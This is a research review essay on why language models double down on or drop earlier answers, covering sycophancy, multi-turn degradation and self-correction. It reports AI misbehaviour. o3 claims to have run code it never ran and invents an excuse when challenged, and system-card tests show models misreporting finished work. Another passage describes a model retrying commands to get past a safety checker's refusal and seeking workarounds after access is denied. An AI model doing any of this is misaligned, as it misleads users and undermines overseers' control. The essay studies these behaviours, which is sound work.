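A likely reason is that the usual reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards the final answer but not sound steps. This gives a model little reward for admitting that it guessed. The solution then reads like a defence of the answer, though the training would produce it even if the model had no motive to be consistent.

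### Working backwards from the user's answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied a case of backward reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", units that each tend to respond to a recognizable concept, and traced which features contributed to each token. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

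The model wrote a chain of thought that gave the cosine as 0.8, as though it had calculated it. The trace showed features for the user's suggested answer, 4, and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 combining into 4 / 5 = 0.8. Suppressing these features made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought ended at the new one. On an easy problem, the square root of 0.64, the trace showed a real calculation, and the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

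Here the user had written the answer down, so the model had no answer of its own to defend. It still invented an intermediate result to fit, much as GPT-4 invented a factor to fit "not prime". A model can therefore reason backward from an answer it didn't give. The target doesn't need to be written down either. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, the same researchers found that features for a possible last word, "rabbit", were active before the line began. Suppressing them made the model write a different line that ended in "habit".

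These results come from a few hand-picked prompts on one model, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation. The method doesn't show why the model used the user's answer. The reason could be a tendency to agree with users, or a sensible guess that someone who did the sum by hand is probably right.

### Reasons given before and after the choice

If writing an answer down creates a commitment, a model should give different reasons after answering than before. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a self-published paper, tests this on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experimenters asked for 30 numerical estimates and planted a misleading figure in each prompt, for example that some sources put Senegal's population at 54 million, when it is about 18 million. The model had to list anything in the prompt that could bias its estimate, either just before or just after giving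 it. The experimenters predicted that the model would mention the planted figure less often afterwards, as a person with an estimate to defend would.

The prediction failed. In the main experiment of 960 replies, the models mentioned the figure in 100% of cases before the estimate and 99.4% after it. However, asking what "could" bias an estimate is a poor test, because the right response is to mention the figure even if it had no influence. When the experimenters reran the test and asked only for things that had actually changed the estimate, the rate dropped to 8.9% before the estimate and 5.0% after it. The wording of the question therefore mattered much more than the order. In the second test, the models also mentioned the figure more often when it appeared to have influenced them. They did so in 41.7% of the 24 replies whose estimate had moved clearly towards it, and in 4.5% of the other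 336.

The paper deserves limited weight. Its introduction still claims that the reports depend on timing, which its results contradict, and the planted figure clearly moved the typical estimate in only 8 of the 60 combinations of question and model. The probing results also show that a model that lists influences first may already have its estimate in its activations, in which case both orders test a model that has already formed its estimate.

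Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compare stated reasons with reasons inferred from behaviour. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes like safety and efficacy. From thousands of these choices, the researchers fitted a formula for how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + ∑ β_f d_f

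Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is A's advantage on attribute f, and β_f is that attribute's weight. The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices across GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 14B, each with and without extended reasoning. It also implies which attribute most influenced each choice.

In one condition, the models picked an option and then named the decisive attribute in the same line. In the other, they scored each attribute in a fresh conversation without choosing an option. The named attribute matched the inferred one 61.0% of the time, and the highest-scoring attribute matched it 61.3% of the time. If committing to an option made models invent reasons for it, the reasons given with a choice should have been less accurate, but overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions.

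Freedman and Toni didn't design the comparison as a test of commitment, and the two formats differ in more than the presence of a choice. The averages also combine large differences in opposite directions. GPT-5-mini without extended reasoning was more accurate without a choice when it judged drugs (78.7% against 66.5%). Qwen3 14B was much more accurate with a choice when it judged policies (70.3% against 46.0%).

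The stated reasons were still partly informative. When the researchers replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the thickness of a label's border, models named the irrelevant attribute as decisive in at most 0.3% of their choices. In 314 cases where the named and inferred attributes differed, removing the named one from the prompt changed the choice 36.0% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the inferred one.

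## Do models give up a wrong answer when challenged or given time to think?

The three explanations predict different reactions when a user objects to an answer. A model with a need to be consistent should resist the objection and look for a way around it, even with more time to reason. A habit learned from text should depend on how the user phrases the objection, because different wording usually leads to different replies, and it should weaken if developers train the model on different examples. On the evidence view, the model should change its answer if the objection contains information and keep it otherwise.

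The effect of further training settles less than the other predictions, since a motive that came from training could also disappear through training.

### Code that o3 never ran

The best-known case of doubling down comes from Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies AI systems. In April 2025 it published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The model could not run code in these conversations, but it sometimes claimed that it had. When one user asked for a large prime number, o3 gave a number and claimed to have found and tested it with a Python program. The user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3. o3 agreed but blamed a slip in copying the number into the chat, and said the real prime was lost because it had closed the program.

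o3 gave up the number at once but defended its story about where the number came from, inventing an accident that made the story compatible with the user's arithmetic. This is close to what a consistency motive predicts, because when the facts ruled out one defence, the model found another.

But the excuse also follows from the transcript, which contained the statements that a program had found and tested the number and that 3 divides it. If both are true, the number must have changed between the program and the chat, and a copying error is the obvious explanation. Someone trying to reconcile the same two statements from a stranger would probably suggest it too.

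Transluce suggested that missing reasoning was part of the cause. Like other OpenAI models of that period, o3 didn't receive its reasoning from earlier turns, so it could only reconstruct what it had done. For a large prime number, the most plausible explanation is that someone used a computer.

Missing reasoning explains why o3 couldn't report what it had done, but not why it was so sure. o3 could have said that it didn't know, or noticed that it had no way to run code. Missing reasoning also can't explain a false claim that o3 made in the same turn as the reasoning. A developer could test Transluce's suggestion by asking a newer model the same questions with its earlier reasoning kept and with it removed. If the suggestion is right, the model should admit more often that no program ran when it can read that reasoning.

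### False reports in current models

Anecdotes like these don't show how common the behaviour is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests that resemble the o3 case. One uses coding tasks that tend to elicit false reports, such as a claim that the model has finished or checked something. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In the other test, the task requires an unavailable search tool, and Sol failed to mention that the tool was missing ten times as often as Astra.

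OpenAI warns that the coding rates don't reflect normal use, because it picked the tasks to provoke dishonesty. It also left out the standard instructions its products use to prevent such behaviour. More importantly, both tests score the model's final message, which no user then questions. They measure how often a model makes false claims. A model that makes fewer has fewer to defend, but the tests don't show how it responds to a challenge.

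Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. This could make a later defence worse, because the transcript contains the confident wording without the doubt, and a model that treats its earlier answer as evidence would take it for a firm judgement. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card for an earlier Opus model, lists a case closer to doubling down, in which Claude kept trying to use a plausible-looking function after the user had corrected it.

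### Dropping a correct answer

Models also abandon correct answers when a user merely objects. In the FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2024) found that asking "Are you sure?" was enough to make models change their answers, which lowered their accuracy. *Certainty robustness* (2026) builds a benchmark around the same question and treats dropping a correct answer as undue deference, because the user has given no reason to doubt it.

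*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested how a Qwen model and a Llama model respond to objections, including plain doubt, a claim of authority and an emotional appeal. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. When the first answer was wrong, Qwen switched to the right one in only 12.5% of cases and Llama in 14.0%.

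The figures don't show that the models defend their errors more firmly than their correct answers. A model with a low recovery rate may give up wrong answers just as readily as right ones, but often switch to other wrong answers. For example, if a model drops its answer to a four-option question 42% of the time, whether or not the answer is right, and then picks at random from the other three, it will go from a wrong answer to the right one only 14% of the time.

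*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Objections without any content made models abandon correct answers but didn't fix wrong ones. Asking the question again didn't fix them either. If asking again doesn't help, the most likely reason is that the model doesn't know the right answer, and then no motive is needed to explain why it persists.

The form of the objection mattered too. The Qwen model gave up its answer more often after "Are you sure?" than after a claim of authority or an emotional appeal, with odds about two and a half times as high. The Llama model gave up its answer most often after the emotional appeal, with odds four times as high as after "Are you sure?" We would expect such differences if these habits depend on each model's training, but two small models are weak evidence for any general claim.

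Users often object and suggest another answer in the same message, as in "I think you're wrong, it was 1912". *Not One Belief* tested the two parts separately and found that for short factual answers, the suggested answer caused almost all the changes of answer. Social pressure alone can't explain this. It fits the continuation view, because the model is more likely to write "1912" once it is in the transcript. It also fits the evidence view, because a user who names a year has probably seen it somewhere.

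### Arguments for the wrong answer

*Who Flips?* tested arguments with no named author before testing the effect of attributing an argument to the model itself. The researchers told a model to write an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, then asked it the question normally in a new session. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice, and asked again. They used 2,052 questions from MMLU, an exam-style test that covers 57 subjects, and switched off the models' reasoning modes.

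| Model | Correct answers dropped after an anonymous argument |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% |

The models were responding to arguments they had written themselves, so the arguments contained nothing they couldn't have produced on their own. On average, the length of the argument hardly mattered. Models dropped 48.4% of their correct answers after a one-sentence argument and 50.2% after a ten-sentence one. If the models were weighing reasons, ten sentences should have had more effect than one, or less if the extra sentences exposed the flaws. Length did affect the two smaller Qwen models, which gave in about ten percentage points more often to the longest arguments than to the shortest. The three most stable models gave in slightly less often to the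 longest arguments, but the difference was not significant.

*Who Flips?* also cites Kim and Khashabi (2025), who found that models often defer to a counterargument in conversation even when they can pick out the correct response if shown the two side by side. In hallucination snowballing, too, the conversation leads a model to write something it can recognize as wrong in another setting.

### How one model can do both

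Anyone who explains doubling down by a need for consistency must add a second motive to explain why models also drop correct answers. One candidate is a wish to please the user. According to *Who Flips?*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue that the human ratings used to train models can reward agreeableness. People have both tendencies, so the combination isn't far-fetched. But a theory with two opposing motives can fit any outcome unless it specifies in advance which one will be stronger in each case.

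Kumaran and colleagues treat models' attachment to a visible answer and their oversensitivity to contradiction as separate effects, but a single rule could produce both failures. Suppose a model answering two-option questions treats any objection as 4:1 evidence against its answer. If it was 98% confident, its confidence falls to about 92% and it keeps the answer. If it was 75% confident, its confidence falls to about 43% and it switches. The rule ignores whether the answer is right, so a model that is very sure of some errors and unsure of some correct answers will defend those errors and give up those correct answers.

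The wording of the user's request also matters. "Can you explain that?" invites an explanation, whereas "Are you sure?" suggests that something is wrong and is often followed by an apology in the conversations that developers use to train assistants. The same model can therefore invent a factor of 9677 when one user asks for an explanation and retract a correct answer when another asks if it is sure.

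o3 did both in one exchange about a prime number. It conceded the point the user could check, that 3 divides the number, and held on to the point the user couldn't check, that it had run a program. A person trying to save face would do the same, but so would a system that accepts whatever the user has shown and keeps the rest of the transcript as it was.

### Answering before the user has finished

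In ordinary conversations, users seldom object outright. More often they add a detail they had left out, and an answer that looked reasonable turns out to be wrong. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models cope with this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, for tasks such as writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. They cut each instruction into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn.

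In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60 for a snowball fight. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and the melting is the last detail on the list. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours. Once it learns about the melting, it should work out that Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours.

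The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. When models received an instruction in pieces over a conversation, their performance was on average 39% lower than when they received it whole in one message. They kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the pieces came as a bullet list in one message, so splitting and rewording the instructions wasn't the main problem. Performance fell even though models often got several attempts in a conversation, which ended as soon as they answered correctly.

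Most of the drop in scores came from inconsistency between runs. When Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, the best runs scored 16% lower than with a single message, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. So a model could often still solve the problem, but a bad early turn could ruin the conversation. According to the researchers, this happens partly because models propose full solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on their earlier wrong attempts, patching them into longer and longer answers. Long replies also contain more assumptions, which a model may later confuse with what the user asked for.

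An additional experiment with two models, on four of the six tasks, shows how much the earlier conversation matters:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with every piece so far repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
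| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, as the list in the second row does. Yet GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower than with the list alone, and GPT-4o-mini about 18 points lower. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts. This is strong evidence that a model's earlier answers keep influencing it even when nobody asks it to defend them.

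The experiment doesn't show that the pull depends on the answers being the model's own, because it never presented the attempts as somebody else's. A person who inherits a colleague's half-finished code may also patch it instead of starting again. One could also delete the attempts. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues found that removing all of the assistant's earlier turns sometimes doesn't harm the conversation. Its literature review also concludes that models may give too much weight to their past wrong turns.

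Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants rather than lack ability, and a method aimed at that misunderstanding greatly reduced the loss. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a model that misjudges whether the user wants an answer now will answer too early, and the early answer then stays in the transcript.

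### Staying with a failing plan

Psychologists have studied a similar human tendency, called escalation of commitment, since Barry Staw's work in the 1970s. People put more money or effort into a failing course of action, especially when they chose it themselves. *CogBias* (2026) cites a finding by Malberg and colleagues (2024) that language models recommend continuing a failing project when the prompt mentions the money already spent, even if stopping has the higher expected value.

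That finding concerns advice about someone's project, so it may reflect how people write about sunk costs rather than any commitment by the model to its own choices. To test for commitment, an experimenter has to vary who made the decision. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes such a test. The model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was a mistake, then rates how likely it is to change course. One version of the prompt attributes the decision to the model, and the other attributes it to someone else. A model with a consistency motive should be less willing to reverse the decision when it appears to be its own.

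OpenAI has current figures for a related behaviour, persisting after a refusal. In one test, a model working in a simulated office meets a barrier, such as an error message that denies it access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. In another test, a second model that checks commands for safety had just refused one. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and Astra never did.

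These models persisted with a task set by a user, often by changing their method, so we can learn little from the results about attachment to an earlier choice. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness to finish the task and a loose reading of instructions. The difference between the two models shows that persistence can change a great deal from one release to the next.

### The same error in the user's text and the model's own

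An error that no one has pointed out gives a model a chance to correct itself without any social pressure. Tsui's experiment, which placed the same error either in the assistant turn or in the user's message, puts a number on how often models miss that chance:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct final answer | error in the assistant turn) / P(correct final answer | error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own turn. The 14 models without a reasoning mode had an average blind spot of 64.5%, which corresponds to the earlier figure of about 36 corrections for every 100. On logic and object-tracking problems, the average was 62.8%. Two commercial models for which Tsui could write the opening of the reply had smaller but still large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

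Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" doesn't tell the model what is wrong or that somebody else wrote the text. If a drive to be consistent were keeping the model from correcting the error, one word would hardly be enough to overcome it. The drive could still explain the result if saying "Wait" commits the speaker to having doubts, so that following them up is consistent. But then the drive favours whatever came last in the transcript, which the continuation view also predicts.

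Tsui points to the scarcity of self-correction in ordinary training examples and to how the models reply. On one set of mathematics problems, they used 179.5% more words of correction, such as "Wait" and "However", when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own turn. On another set, they used 73.6% more. He suggests that this difference arises because the people who write and rate example answers prefer a polished reply to one that makes a mistake and then fixes it.

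Tsui also looked for a cause inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He recorded their activations at the last token of the error, then subtracted the average for errors in the user's message from the average for errors in the assistant turn. When he steered the models away from the resulting direction, towards their state when a user has made the mistake, they corrected more of the errors in their own turn. With stronger steering, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as though its own text were a message to answer.

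"Wait" barely moved either model along this direction, so it seems to work in a different way. That leaves two obstacles to self-correction. The first is that the model treats text in its own turn differently, as a theory of ownership would predict, although here the speaker label and the text's position change together. The second is that nothing in the text prompts the model to check.

### Training models to backtrack

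To see whether training could remove the blind spot, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on only 5,306 examples of written-out reasoning, which often include false starts and corrections. He also tested a version of the same model that DeepSeek had trained on about 600,000 reasoning examples from its R1 model.

| Problems with a planted error | Blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B | After 5,306 examples | DeepSeek's version |
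|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 82.9% | 8.8% | 49.0% |
| School mathematics | 97.1% | 34.7% | 13.4% |
| Harder mathematics | 88.9% | 21.2% | 0.5% |

Training on the 5,306 examples reduced the blind spot by 76.0% on average. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, but the model improved on mathematics problems, so it probably learned a general habit of checking rather than new facts. On the harder problems, the retrained model was still right only 29.5% of the time when the error was the user's and 23.2% when it was in its own turn.

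Models with a reasoning mode had little or no blind spot. Among them, the Qwen3 models allow a direct comparison because the same weights can run with or without reasoning. Qwen3 32B recovered from 4.5% of the planted errors without reasoning, 79.3% when "Wait" was added without reasoning, and 89.4% with reasoning. A stable drive to stand by earlier statements should show up in both modes, but a habit learned from two kinds of training text can depend on which mode the transcript indicates.

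More reasoning doesn't always help. Step-by-step prompts greatly reduced errors in the 2023 snowballing study, but longer reasoning did not reliably stop Claude Sonnet 4 from rating its own code favourably. In Laban and colleagues' test conversations, the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. Their replies were 33% longer on average, which left room for more assumptions.

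The difference may come from the kind of error the model has to find. Tsui's planted errors are wrong steps in a calculation, which a model can spot by rechecking the steps. When a model assumes too early that Jay's snowballs don't melt, no step in the calculation is wrong, and the model can find the error only by comparing its old answer with a new message. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* notes that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is. Training on reasoning has taught models to reread what they are currently writing, but perhaps not yet to reconsider an answer from three turns ago.
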